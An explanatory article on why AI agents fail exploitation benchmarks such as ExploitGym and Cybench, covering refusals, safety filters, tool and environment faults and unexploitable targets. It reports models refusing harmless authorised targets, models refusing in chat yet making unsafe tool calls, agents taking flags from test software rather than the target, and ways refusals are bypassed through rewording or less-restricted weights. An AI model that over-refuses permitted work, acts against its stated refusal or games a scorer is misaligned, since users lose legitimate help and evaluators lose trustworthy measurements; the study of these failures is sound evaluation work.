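# Why AI agents fail exploitation benchmarks: refusals, tool errors, unexploitable targets and real difficulty

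## How an exploitation benchmark works and what a failed run can mean

An exploitation benchmark uses a set of tasks to measure whether an AI agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The agent is a language model that works in a test environment, where it can run commands, read files and write programs over many steps without a person directing each one. Each run ends as a success or a failure, and the benchmark score is the share of successes. AI developers watch this ability closely. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names it as one of the main reasons Anthropic held back a general release of its model Claude Mythos Preview.

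Even the strongest agents still fail often. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of the model of that name, OpenAI reported a score of 42.4% on ExploitGym, a large exploitation benchmark from May 2026. The remaining 57.6% count as failures, which are hard to interpret. The agent may have been too weak for the task, but it may also have refused it, worked with broken tools, or faced a target that nobody could have exploited.

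### From a vulnerability to an exploit

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that might let someone do what the software should forbid, though many flaws do nothing worse than crash a program. The first solid evidence of a vulnerability is usually a proof-of-vulnerability input, which triggers the flaw without yet achieving an attack. An example is a malformed image file that crashes an image viewer. Researchers find many of these inputs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of partly random inputs and keeping the ones that break it.

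An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to cause actual harm, such as running code that the attacker has no right to run. Exploiting a bug is a large step beyond reproducing it. According to Cheng and colleagues, proof that someone can reach and reproduce a bug doesn't show whether an attacker could do anything with it.

Older benchmarks mostly tested the earlier step. In *CyberGym*, a 2025 benchmark with 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 software projects, the agent gets a program's code and a description of a flaw in it, and has to produce an input that reproduces the flaw. ExploitGym begins where that task ends. According to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026), a talk about CyberGym brought together two teams that were separately planning a test of exploitation. Zhun Wang at UC Berkeley, who had worked on CyberGym, was on one team, and Nico Schiller at the Max Planck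 Institute for Security and Privacy was on the other.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in a browser component whose five-line proof-of-vulnerability input crashed only a debug build, a version of the program with extra internal checks for developers. On the ordinary release build, the input produced a harmless error message, which gave little sign that the flaw could be exploited. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 still developed a working exploit from it, but failed when the researchers switched the standard defences back on.

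### What happens in a run

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, each based on a real vulnerability that the software's maintainers have since fixed. Of these, 520 come from userspace programs (software that runs outside the operating system's core, such as the video tool FFmpeg), 185 from V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and related browsers, and 193 from the Linux kernel, the operating system's core.

A run combines a model, a harness and a target. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions, memory and a budget. Wang and colleagues ran most models in their developer's own coding harness, such as Claude Code for Claude models and Codex CLI for GPT models, and added no tools made specially for vulnerability analysis. The target is a separate machine, or a software imitation of one, that runs the vulnerable program.

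The agent receives the program's source code and build scripts, the compiled program with a script that launches it, a written description of the vulnerability, and the proof-of-vulnerability input. By default it does not receive the patch that later fixed the flaw, which would point to the root cause. The agent then works in a loop in which the model proposes an action and the harness carries it out and returns the output. The agent can study the program in its own workspace, try unlimited inputs against the target, and have the target reset to a clean state. A network filter blocks nearly everything except routine software downloads. The agent gets one attempt per task, with a two-hour limit. The transcript is the full record of its messages, tool calls and tool outputs.

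The two-hour limit affects the score. In a side experiment with six hours per task, Claude Mythos Preview kept succeeding at more tasks well after the second hour, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 stopped making progress within thirty minutes. Instructions can also affect the score, and the published accounts of them differ slightly. Cheng and colleagues state that all models had identical prompts, but according to the benchmark paper, Claude Mythos Preview had an additional instruction file.

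Mitigations are standard defences, such as randomised memory addresses, that make a vulnerability harder or impossible to exploit. ExploitGym's operators can switch them on or off for each task, and they were off in the main runs. Wang and colleagues then repeated only the solved tasks with mitigations on, and most of the exploits stopped working. An agent that failed in the main runs therefore failed against software that was easier to exploit than it would normally be.

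Scoring has two stages. In the first, the agent must submit a flag, a secret value that the system newly generates for each target and stores where the agent should only be able to read it after a successful exploit. A correct flag shows that the agent ran code without authorisation. In the second stage, another AI agent reviews the transcript and files to decide whether the exploit used the intended vulnerability. Even with a correct flag, the run counts as a failure if the first agent found an easier flaw nearby or reproduced a known public exploit.

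Under this rule, GPT-5.5 got credit for only 120 of the 210 tasks in which it captured the flag. The other 90 runs count as failures even though the agent broke into the target. The rule makes sense for judging how dangerous a particular flaw is or for comparing two agents on the same problem, but it means that a failed run in ExploitGym isn't evidence that the agent did no damage.

The judges look fairly reliable. On 58 transcripts that two of the paper's authors had labelled by hand, a judge built on GPT-5.5 agreed with the human label every time, and a judge built on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56. In both of its mistakes, the Opus judge credited an exploit of an unrelated bug. It was the only judge for the Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 runs, so those two counts may be very slightly too high. For the other models, both judges scored every captured flag, and people settled the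 disagreements.

### Four conditions for a success

Wang and colleagues state the difficulty with failures in their own list of limitations. Some failures, they write, may come from refusals, from tool misuse or from other causes that have nothing to do with how hard the exploit is to craft, and others from vulnerabilities that no one could exploit, where success is impossible. One can turn their list around and ask what has to go right. A success needs four things:

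1. The agent attempts the task (A).
2. Its tools and the test environment work (T).
3. The target is exploitable (E).
4. The agent builds the exploit (B).

The first condition fails when the model refuses, meaning that it declines all or part of the task on safety grounds. It also fails when a safety filter, a separate system, blocks or diverts requests to a deployed model, regardless of what the model would have done. ExploitGym's main runs avoided these filters through trusted access, the programmes under which developers lift them for vetted security researchers. Refusals still occurred, including 36 from GPT-5.4.

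The second condition can fail because of the agent or the test setup. In tool misuse, the agent calls a tool wrongly, misreads its output or does not use a tool it has. In an environment fault, the test setup is broken, so a correct action fails. Both look the same in the scores, but they need different fixes because tool misuse is a weakness of the agent and an environment fault is a mistake by the people who built the test.

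A target fails the third condition when the vulnerability cannot produce the required outcome in the given configuration. For example, turning on mitigations may make an exploitable flaw unexploitable. ExploitGym does not include a known working exploit for every task, so nobody has confirmed that all its tasks meet this condition. The benchmark's authors estimate that 60–70% of the tasks are solvable in the standard configuration, according to *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, a Substack post whose writer asked them by email.

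The remaining kind of failure is an exploit-construction failure, in which the agent tried, its tools worked and the target was exploitable, but the agent could not build the exploit. Most readers have this failure in mind when they see a low score. Some runs that fail the fourth condition are less clear-cut. The agent may make an early stop, ending the run with budget left and the goal unmet, or it may run out of time. If the target was exploitable, both kinds of run count against B, although a longer run might have succeeded.

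The four conditions combine by the ordinary chain rule of probability:

P(success) = P(A) × P(T | A) × P(E | A, T) × P(B | A, T, E)

The vertical bar means "given that". The first factor is the share of tasks that the agent attempts. The second is the share of attempted tasks in which the tools and environment work. The third is the share of the remaining tasks in which the target is exploitable, and the last is the share of those exploitable tasks for which the agent builds the exploit. Since each factor counts only the tasks that passed the previous ones, the product equals the raw success rate (successes divided by all tasks) without further assumptions.

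Without the conditioning bars, this is true only if the conditions are independent across tasks, and there are good reasons to think they aren't. The same assumption is needed to measure how often an agent refuses, how often environments break and how many targets are impossible in separate experiments, and then multiply the results.

Kernel tasks are the clearest case. Claude Mythos Preview solved about 21% of the userspace tasks and 6% of the kernel tasks. Wang and colleagues attribute the kernel's general difficulty partly to timing that an attacker cannot fully control and partly to debugging, because a crashed kernel returns very little information about the failure. This lack of information makes an exploit harder to build and presumably also makes tool output easier to misread, so T and B would both fall.

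E and B are probably correlated as well. Within the V8 tasks, agents did better on flaws reported by people than on flaws found by a fuzzer. The paper's explanation is that people tend to report serious bugs with a clear use to an attacker, while many fuzzer crashes are shallow or hard to exploit directly. If so, in a group of tasks where more targets are exploitable, those targets may also be easier to exploit. Refusals could also follow a pattern, for instance if a model refuses most often when a task looks most like a real attack, but the published totals don't show whether they do.

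### One hundred tasks, one score

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and succeeds on 20. The table below shows four explanations, each of which would produce that result. The explanations and numbers are invented. Each failed run appears once, under the first condition it failed.

| Main cause of failure | Not attempted | Tools or environment failed | Target not exploitable | Exploit not built | Successes | Success rate once A, T and E hold |
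|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real difficulty | 5 | 5 | 10 | 60 | 20 | 20 of 80 (25%) |
| Refusals | 60 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Broken setup | 5 | 50 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Impossible targets | 5 | 5 | 65 | 5 | 20 | 20 of 25 (80%) |

The raw success rate is 20% in every row. The last column gives a conditional success rate, which is the success rate among only the runs or tasks that meet a stated requirement, here that the first three conditions held. It ranges from 25% to 80%, so someone who saw only the raw score couldn't tell a mediocre exploit builder from a very good one.

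The rows also lead to different predictions. If real difficulty is the main cause, the score will rise mostly when agents get better at building exploits or get more time. If impossible targets are the main cause, the score can hardly rise at all, because 65 tasks are impossible and even a perfect agent could reach at most 35.

If refusals are the main cause of failure, the score could rise quickly without any gain in skill, either because the developer trained the model to refuse less or because a user found a wording that it accepted. The size of the rise depends on whether the agent's refusals are independent of its ability to do the tasks. The agent succeeded on 20 of the 40 tasks that it attempted. If it succeeded at the same rate on the 60 that it refused, it would gain another 30 successes and the score would rise to 50%. If it refused only tasks that it could not have done, the score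 would stay at 20%, and if it could have done all 60, the score would reach 80%. The table is consistent with all three outcomes, because a refused run provides no evidence about the conditions that come after the first. Some of the 60 refused tasks may also have targets that are impossible to exploit, but the table counts them as refusals because it records only the first thing that went wrong in each run.

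The 20 successes don't need this sorting. If an agent built a working exploit from the intended vulnerability, then it attempted the task, its tools and environment worked well enough, the target was exploitable, and the agent was able to exploit it. That verification is only as reliable as the judge, and a single success does not show that the agent would succeed again. A failure shows only that at least one of these four conditions did not hold. Before counting it as evidence of weak exploitation ability, somebody has to rule out the other three causes, and the score alone does not provide the information needed to do that.

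Other runs' successes can show that some of the targets an agent failed on were exploitable. All the runs that Wang and colleagues report, including the six-hour ones, together exploited 239 of the 898 targets, while the best single agent exploited 157 in its two-hour runs. At least 82 of that agent's failures were therefore on targets that another run exploited, so those failures can't be explained by impossible targets. The results alone don't show whether each of the 659 targets that no run exploited was impossible or just too hard for every agent tested. The only exceptions are some of the kernel tasks, which are known to be exploitable because they come from a Google programme to which people had already submitted working exploits.

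## Refusals and safety filters

For some current models, refusals or safety filters are the main reason for a low score on security tasks. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Cybench, a set of 39 hacking challenges from four security competitions. All 117 runs ended in a refusal before the model called any tools. They attribute the resulting 0% score to a policy filter and do not treat it as evidence of zero ability.

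### Trained refusals, filters and diversion

Developers train models to refuse requests that look harmful, and a model keeps this behavior whichever service runs it. A safety filter is part of the service, and it can block a request or send it to a weaker model than the one the evaluator chose.

Diversion to a weaker model is probably the hardest of these to notice. A refusal produces a written reply and a block usually produces an error code, but a diverted run can look like an ordinary failed attempt. Unless the developer discloses the switch, the evaluator will attribute the weaker model's failure to the stronger one.

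Wang and colleagues note that refusals learned in training may remain under trusted access, because the two programmes used for ExploitGym's main runs, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, lift only the filters that act while the model is in use. Lifting a filter should also end any diversion it causes, but an evaluator would have to confirm this for each programme, because access comes in tiers. For example, the first tier of OpenAI's verification does not give access to its specialised model gpt-5.5-cyber.

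### ExploitGym with the filters on and off

Wang and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of a filter's effect by running GPT-5.5 with and without OpenAI's default filters. The agent succeeded 120 times with the filters off, but never with them on under default prompting. In 88.2% of the filtered cases, the filter stopped the agent before its first tool call. In the rest, an average of 4.4 requests reached the model, and the agent never got past studying the target.

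The filtered score of 0% indicates what an ordinary customer could do with GPT-5.5 under default prompting, but it does not measure the model's exploitation ability, since the same model scored 13.4% without the filters.

Trained refusals were much rarer. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks, or 4.0% of the benchmark, and GLM-5.1 refused 23, or 2.6%. GPT-5.4 solved 54 tasks, or 6.0%. Its score would be 6.3% (54 of 862) if the tasks it refused were excluded, and 10.0% if it had solved all of them. GLM-5.1 solved only four tasks, or 0.4%, and would have scored 3.0% if it had solved every task it refused. The 10.0% and 3.0% scores are very unlikely, because both models failed at nearly everything they attempted.

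Neither trusted-access programme covers GLM-5.1, which comes from another developer, so its 23 refusals are weaker evidence about training than GPT-5.4's 36. Wang and colleagues do not report refusal counts for the other five models or say how they defined a refusal. Some runs that ended early for a stated technical reason may have been refusals.

### How evaluators detect a refusal

Kassianik and colleagues combine two signals to detect refusals. The first is phrase matching, which counts a message from the model as a refusal if it contains text, calls no tool and matches a list of phrases that express apology, inability or policy. The second is provider metadata, in this case a label that the developer's service attaches to a reply to show that a content filter intervened.

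Phrase matching can mistake failures for refusals and can also miss refusals. An agent that has run out of ideas may write that it is unable to find the flag, which is worded much like a refusal. A model can also decline without using any of the listed phrases. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1 Codex Max refused with the same short apology every time, which is easy to match with a phrase list. Other models' refusals were harder to match because they gave reasons, such as American computer-crime law or the fact that the address belonged to a real website.

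Metadata identifies blocks more reliably, but only those that the provider labels. It doesn't include trained refusals, and a diverted request might have no label. Kassianik and colleagues merge the two signals into one count, so their totals don't show how many of a model's refusals came from its training and how many from a filter.

Another option is to use a second model as a judge. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5 each request and its reply to classify. Claude Fable 5 agreed with its classifications on 97.4% of 538 examples. However, both judges are Anthropic models and may share blind spots, and agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement with people.

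A judge also needs rules for ambiguous cases. Gupta and colleagues count a reply that complies but adds disclaimers as compliance, and they don't count an empty reply or a bare tool call as a refusal. These rules are sensible for their purpose, but in an exploitation benchmark, the rule on empty replies would count an agent that silently does nothing as one that tried and failed.

Partial refusals are harder to detect. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that scores separate stages of a security test, checks only a model's initial response and records a refusal only when the model clearly does not attempt the task. A model that writes a deliberately weak or incomplete exploit therefore counts as having tried.

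Claude 3.7's low score for writing exploits could be due to the model holding back or to a limit on the length of its replies. It came first of nine models at finding and sorting weaknesses, but tied for last at writing exploits that worked, with 11%. It also produced three of the benchmark's six recorded refusals, so it may have held back in other runs too. But it was also the only model limited to 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words) per reply, which could have cut longer scripts short.

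An agent may also refuse partway through a run and then continue. Kassianik and colleagues ran a second, defensive benchmark, BOTS v1, in which agents investigate a past attack by searching logs. Claude Fable 5 had refusal events in 5 of 93 runs but earned 88.4% of the points. A run with a refusal can still earn points if a later or repeated attempt gives the right answer, so a refusal in a transcript doesn't show that the refusal caused a failure.

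In *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, David and Gervais (2026) label strict refusals, partial refusals and suppressed actions separately, and give every failed run one main cause. Two models then relabelled 120 transcripts without seeing the original labels. Agreement was high on whether a run had succeeded and whether the agent had refused, but poor on the finer types of failure in the hardest tasks. Open refusals, at least, seem to be among the easier causes of failure to audit.

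### Refusing in words and acting anyway

All of these methods become less reliable when an agent's words don't match its actions. Gupta and colleagues tested this with 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. They wrote each request in matched versions, including one for plain chat and one for a model with tools, such as a function that retrieves patient records. They then used twenty fixed rules to check the tool calls for forbidden actions, such as requests for protected data.

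The five models refused between 44% and 76% of the harmful requests in chat. In the ordinary version with tools, they made an unsafe tool call on between 10% and 52% of the requests they had refused in chat. This gap was largest for Qwen3-14B, even though its chat refusal rate of 75% was nearly the highest. It was smallest for Command R 7B, partly because that model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests. All of those calls were unsafe.

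*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found the same pattern in six frontier models. It persisted in 219 cases even when the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request) stressed safety. The wording of that prompt changed the rate of safe tool calls by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model.

Neither study used exploitation tasks, and in Gupta and colleagues' study the version with tools also names the tools the model should use, so the presence of tools is not the only difference between versions. Even so, the refusal rate on chat questions seems a poor predictor of how many benchmark runs an agent will refuse. An evaluator also has to read the tool calls alongside the text. If an agent writes that it will not attack the target, then tries and fails, a text-only detector will record a refusal instead of a failed attempt. Kassianik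 and colleagues partly guard against this by counting a message as a refusal only if it contains no tool call. An agent may also describe a tool fault as a policy refusal, which no text-based method would catch.

### What happens to a refused run in the score

After finding the refusals, an evaluator must decide how to handle them. Yang and colleagues rerun a refused case with the same input and do not count the refusal as a capability failure. This hardly affected their results, because they found only 6 refusals (0.93%) in 648 runs of the two stages that produce exploits. However, the nine models they tested, which include GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, are now old.

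Rerunning works when refusals are rare and partly random, because a second try usually produces an attempt. It would probably not have helped with Claude Fable 5, which refused in all 117 of its Cybench runs.

By contrast, Kassianik and colleagues' harness aborts a Cybench run at the first refusal it detects and counts the run as a failure. The table below compares the published scores with scores that exclude the refused runs. The success counts were calculated from the published percentages and rounded to whole runs.

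| Model | Refused runs (of 117) | Successes | Score with refusals as failures | Score without refused runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 110 | 94.1% | 110 of 110 (100%) |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 0 | 101 | 86.4% | 101 of 117 (86%) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 93 | 79.5% | 93 of 107 (87%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 89 | 76.2% | 89 of 112 (79%) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 77 | 65.8% | 77 of 78 (99%) |
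| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 | 11 | 9.4% | 11 of 11 (100%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 117 | 0 | 0.0% | no runs left |

The models rank differently depending on the rule. GPT-5.6 Sol is second to last under one rule and tied for first under the other, while DeepSeek v4 Flash, which never refused, drops from second place to fifth. Refusals also distort the cost figures. Sol appears to be the cheapest model at $0.42 per solved challenge, largely because a refused run costs almost nothing.

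The percentages in the last column may be misleading. Sol's 100% is based on eleven runs, and those may be the runs whose tasks looked least like an attack, since Cybench includes cryptography and forensics challenges as well as exploitation. GPT-5.5 and Terra had only one ordinary failure between them, which is also odd. Either the two models almost never failed at a challenge they didn't refuse, or the phrase list counted some agents as refusing when they had only given up.

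Around July 20, 2026, the evaluators' account passed the first tier of OpenAI's verification, and they reran the three GPT-5.6 models. Sol's score rose from 9.4% to 87.2% and Terra's from 65.8% to 85.5%, but Luna's fell from 79.5% to 72.6%. These runs are a partial check on the earlier scores that excluded refusals, and all three models scored 13 to 14 points lower than they had by that measure.

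The refused tasks may have been harder, so that leaving them out inflated the models' scores. But all three models also lost between 12 and 14 points on the defensive benchmark, where none of them had refused anything in the earlier runs. Something other than refusals must have changed there, perhaps on the provider's side. If the same change lowered the Cybench scores by a similar amount, the earlier scores that excluded refusals may have been roughly accurate when they were measured. That is a guess, since a point on one benchmark isn't equivalent to a point on the other. Kassianik and colleagues decline to attribute the differences to verification alone, because the run dates and the provider's systems may have differed too.

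Both rules have legitimate uses. Counting refusals as failures measures the deployed product, which matters to a security team deciding what to buy. Excluding refusals is an attempt to estimate what the model could do without its safeguards, and the accuracy of that estimate depends on how closely the refused tasks resemble the others.

### Refusals follow the look of the target

There is good evidence against that assumption. Jones and colleagues' framework for deciding when an agent should refuse security work sorts targets into three groups. An agent should always refuse to attack red targets, which are systems in government, healthcare, the power grid and transport. It should always accept green targets, such as competition servers and practice targets on the user's own machine. All other targets are yellow, and the right response depends on context. By this standard, ExploitGym's targets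 are green and every refusal there is a mistake, although a developer may prefer some mistaken refusals to mistakenly allowing harmful attacks.

The benchmark that goes with the framework covers flaws in websites. In its easiest mode, 20 practice pages run on a harmless local server. The researchers measured proficiency, P, with the server presented as what it is. They then presented the same pages under the address of a real public website and measured the refusal rate, R. Since the pages are still harmless, a refusal counts as excessive caution. Multiplying the two results, as if they were independent, gives a utility score:

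U = P × (1 − R)

Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max refused every task, so their utility was zero. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 85% of the time and had a utility of 13%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 13% of the time and had a utility of 74%. Dividing each model's utility by the share of tasks it accepted gives a proficiency of roughly 85% for both, so refusals account for nearly all of the difference in utility. Nemotron Super 120B refused only 3% of the time but had a utility of 2% because it often failed at basic agent work.

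Refusal rates also depended heavily on the kind of target. In a harder mode, the researchers embedded vulnerable pages in real websites from the red sectors, where an agent should refuse. Six of the eight models refused at most 5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had refused every harmless page, refused none of these. GPT-5.2 was the most cautious at 62%, followed by GPT-5.1 Codex Max at 21%. All eight models predate the current generation, so the rates are probably out of date. But if refusals depend this much on how a task looks, the tasks refused in a benchmark are unlikely to be a random sample of its tasks, and a refusal rate from one benchmark can't be used to correct the score from another.

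### Whether a model that refuses less is still the same model

Another way around the problem is to test a version of the model that refuses less. Third parties make and publish such versions of many models by altering their publicly available weights, the numbers that training produces. If the alteration affected only refusals, the new version's score would show what the original could do if it did not refuse.

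David and Gervais tested four pairs of this kind on 30 authorised security tasks. The tasks were small local exercises in five groups: locating a flaw, checking whether an attacker could reach it, showing that it could be triggered, verifying a patch and writing a report. Each standard model and its less restricted counterpart had the same tools and budget and ran every task five times, for 150 runs per version. The researchers also scored grounding from zero to five, based on whether the agent read the right files and named the relevant evidence in its answer.

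| Model | Success, standard | Success, less restricted | Grounding, standard | Grounding, less restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% | 14.0% | 3.27 | 3.91 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% | 10.7% | 1.64 | 4.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% | 2.0% | 3.17 | 3.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 0.0% | 2.80 | 0.21 |

For the two Gemma models, the gap is too large to be chance, but the transcripts don't support the conclusion that safety training had hidden their ability. Neither version of the 31B model ever refused or held back an action, so removing refused runs would not have changed its score. The standard version read the right files but often named the wrong function or left out the evidence. Adding a statement that the work was authorised and defensive didn't help, and the standard model still failed all 50 runs on a subset of ten tasks.

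David and Gervais had set four conditions for blaming safety training. The less restricted version had to do better, the standard version had to show more refusals or omissions, the losses had to occur in steps specific to security work, and ordinary programming tasks had to show no comparable gap. The Gemma models did not meet the last condition, because the less restricted versions were also much better at ordinary programming. The alteration, or some other difference between the versions, had affected much more than security work.

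In the Llama pair, by contrast, the less restricted version was much worse at using the tools. It had tool failures in 124 of 150 runs, against 35 for the standard version, and solved none, while the standard version solved five. Using its score to measure Llama's ability without refusals would therefore wrongly suggest that the model had none. The difference between the two Qwen versions is small enough to be chance.

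The study is a limited guide to exploitation because the models are small by current standards, success rates are low throughout, and no version of any model solved the tasks closest to exploitation, which required showing that a flaw can be triggered. It does show that a version that refuses less can also be more or less capable than the original model, so its score can't be taken as what the original would achieve without refusals.

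Trusted access allows a cleaner comparison because it removes a filter around the model and should leave the model itself unchanged. The two GPT-5.5 results on ExploitGym are therefore easier to interpret than any of these pairs. But trusted access doesn't remove trained refusals, and there is still no measurement of what GPT-5.4 could have done on the 36 tasks it refused.

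## Tool mistakes and broken test environments

An agent that accepts a task can still fail before its skill at building exploits matters. For example, it may try to start a debugger, a program for inspecting other programs while they run, and learn nothing useful. The debugger may be broken or missing from the harness, the harness may have cut off the relevant output, or the agent may have gotten the command wrong.

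When a run fails because of a broken debugger, the failure is a measurement error because it reflects the test environment rather than the agent. Evaluators should fix the task and repeat the run, or exclude the task.

A missing tool or truncated output is a harness limit. The resulting score is accurate for the model with those tools, but the same model might do better with others. ExploitGym's general coding harnesses have such a limit by design, since they include no special tools for vulnerability analysis.

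Evaluators disagree about how to interpret tool misuse, such as a mistyped command. Some count operating tools as part of exploitation ability, while others discount any mistake that a small change to the harness would prevent.

### Broken targets

A benchmark can break without anyone changing it. The XBOW benchmark, which several of the studies below use, is a set of 104 web hacking challenges from the security company XBOW. Evaluators have to download outside software to build the challenges. On April 7, 2026, 39 of the 104 no longer built on a clean machine because some of that software had become unavailable, according to pwnkit's *how to read an ai pentest benchmark leaderboard* (2026), a vendor's blog post. If those 39 counted as failures, no agent could score above 62.5%. An agent that solved 52 of the remaining 65 would score 50% on the whole set but 80% on the challenges that worked.

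Earlier evaluators evidently had working copies. ProjectDiscovery, another security vendor, claims that its agent Neo solved 98 of the 104 challenges when Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, was current. Two XBOW scores from different dates may therefore be based on different numbers of working challenges, even if both evaluators report a total of 104.

Koyalwar, a researcher at the same company, discarded six of 60 targets from the Argus benchmark as broken before scoring. *Watching Agents Work*, the resulting August 2026 audit, examines how agents behave during web attacks. It covered 189 runs, according to ProjectDiscovery. The closed models, all from Anthropic, together solved 48 of the remaining 54 targets, or 89%. Counting the six broken targets would have lowered that figure to 80%. This difference of about nine points is larger than the gap of about seven points between the closed models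 and the open-weight ones, which together solved 52 of the 54. Koyalwar does not explain how to recognise a broken target, so another evaluator might have discarded a different number.

Faults can also produce false successes. In six challenges, an agent could get the flag without exploiting anything, such as by making an ordinary purchase on the site. It is unclear whether these are the same six that Koyalwar discarded. In several other runs, the agent took the flag from the test software instead of the target. Koyalwar saw this most often on tasks with no solution.

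Many faults are harder to notice than a failed build. METR (2024), a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, lists common ones in its guidance for evaluators. A scoring program may reject a correct answer, a file may be corrupted, or the agent may be more isolated than the evaluators intended. A busy model service can also stall the agent until something it was using expires. These delays could matter in ExploitGym if the two-hour clock keeps running while the agent waits for a reply.

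### What the harness leaves out

Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example of a harness limit in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*. CTFs, or capture the flag contests, are hacking competitions on which many security benchmarks are based. They chose 30 XBOW challenges and solved all of them by hand, so impossible targets can't explain the agents' failures. They then built three harnesses for GPT-5, ranging from a single agent to a team with a planner, an executor and an evaluator that reviews each action. For comparison, they ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. Each setup solved 19 of the 30 challenges.

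Three of the 30 challenges involve flaws that take effect only when a browser displays a page. The planner recognised the flaw in all three, but the agents had no browser and failed each time. Across all 30 challenges, the planner identified the correct flaw in 23, and the team solved 19 of those. The missing browser accounts for three of the four failures that followed a correct plan. Without those three challenges, the team turned 19 of 20 correct plans into working exploits, so it carried out plans much more reliably than its overall score of 63% suggests.

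Bouchari and colleagues describe the missing browser as an environmental limitation. Here it counts as a harness limit, because the targets worked as designed and the agents lacked the tool they needed to attack them. The score of 19 out of 30 is correct for those agents, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 can't exploit this type of flaw, because GPT-5 was tested without a browser.

Another challenge required several actions at almost the same moment. Bouchari and colleagues blame the failure in the three custom harnesses on their design, which carried out one action at a time. Claude Code can start several agents in parallel, but Opus 4.5 did not work out that it needed to, so in that setup the agent failed to use a tool it had. The custom harnesses may also have been less limited than they seem, because their agents could write and run Python programs that send several requests at once.

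Truncation is difficult to classify as well. METR treats it as a simple bug if the harness cuts off part of the task instructions by accident. But a harness has to shorten something during a long run, because the model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once. Removing too much may lose a line the agent needs, while removing too little can fill the context window before the agent finishes. A setting that works for one task may be wrong for another, so evaluators can't fix it once for the whole benchmark.

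### Mistakes with working tools

PentestEval lists what goes wrong when models write exploits. For this test, Yang and colleagues gave each model a known weakness, the target's address and the aim of the attack. The model then wrote either a Python program or a single command for an existing security tool, using the tool's documentation. On average, 69% of these programs and commands ran without syntax errors, but only 26% achieved the intended effect.

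From the failed outputs, Yang and colleagues identified four kinds of mistake:

- Missing parameters occurred in nearly half of the failed samples. One exploit needed twelve parameters, but GPT-4o supplied only four.
- Loss of critical syntax occurred in about a third. The models dropped or altered special characters that the attack depended on, apparently because they took them for errors.
- Invented dependencies were files, scripts or web addresses that did not exist.
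- Incorrect tool use meant invalid options or combinations of options. It was the main source of failure for single commands.

Yang and colleagues had run each scenario's full attack and confirmed that it worked, so broken targets are an unlikely explanation. But not all four kinds are purely tool mistakes. A model could omit a parameter because it used a well-documented tool carelessly, or because it misunderstood what the attack needed, which is an error in exploit logic.

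Some of the figures for single commands are also hard to accept. Yang and colleagues report that 1% of Qwen-Max's commands were valid and 95% achieved the intended effect. They define both measures as shares of all executions, so the two figures can't both be right. This makes the benchmark's comparison between commands and Python programs doubtful.

These first attempts probably also contain more crude errors than an agent's finished work. The models wrote each exploit without seeing what happened when it ran, whereas an agent in ExploitGym can see error messages and try again. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues sent 36 outputs with syntax errors back to the models, along with the error messages, and the models repaired 62% on average within five attempts. The repaired versions only had to run without errors, so the test doesn't show how many of the attacks would have worked.

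The wording of an input can make a model look less skilled than it is. Yang and colleagues examined errors that models made when deciding which weaknesses applied to a target, and about half came from misread version numbers. Models made mistakes when a range of affected versions was written in mathematical symbols but succeeded when the same range was written in words. A harness could convert the symbols to words automatically.

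Koyalwar read the logs of 54 failures and found that feedback does not remove every such mistake. (The number of usable targets is also 54, apparently by coincidence.) In 46 of the failures, the agent attacked the right flaw but could not finish the attack. One agent worked out the entire attack but failed because it encoded one character incorrectly in a web form. Another read the right machine name in a configuration file, then sent 24 requests in a row to the wrong machine.

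### Two types of failure in 200 runs

In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that better tools removed some failures. Penetration testing means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The researchers ran five published agent systems on XBOW, on 13 practice machines, and on GOAD, a simulated company network of five machines. XBOW challenges typically take one to three steps, while a successful attack on GOAD takes five to ten.

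They then examined 200 failed runs, 40 from each system, in proportion to the benchmarks. Two researchers coded the runs independently, without a fixed list of categories, and settled disagreements by discussion. They do not report how often they agreed.

They coded a failure as Type A if the agent described the right attack but carried it out badly, for example with a malformed command or without a tool it needed. They coded it as Type B if the agent lost its way after using its tools successfully, which suggested that its tools and knowledge were adequate. They assigned the labels before changing any tools, so the labels are predictions about which failures better tools would fix.

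Type A accounted for 42% of the failures, with 26% due to missing tools and incorrect syntax and 16% due to misread output and gaps in knowledge. Type B accounted for the other 58%, divided among forgetting earlier findings (18%), committing too early to one line of attack (16%), balancing exploration and attack poorly (12%) and failing to connect the steps of an attack (12%). Type A made up 68% of failures on XBOW, while Type B made up 79% on GOAD.

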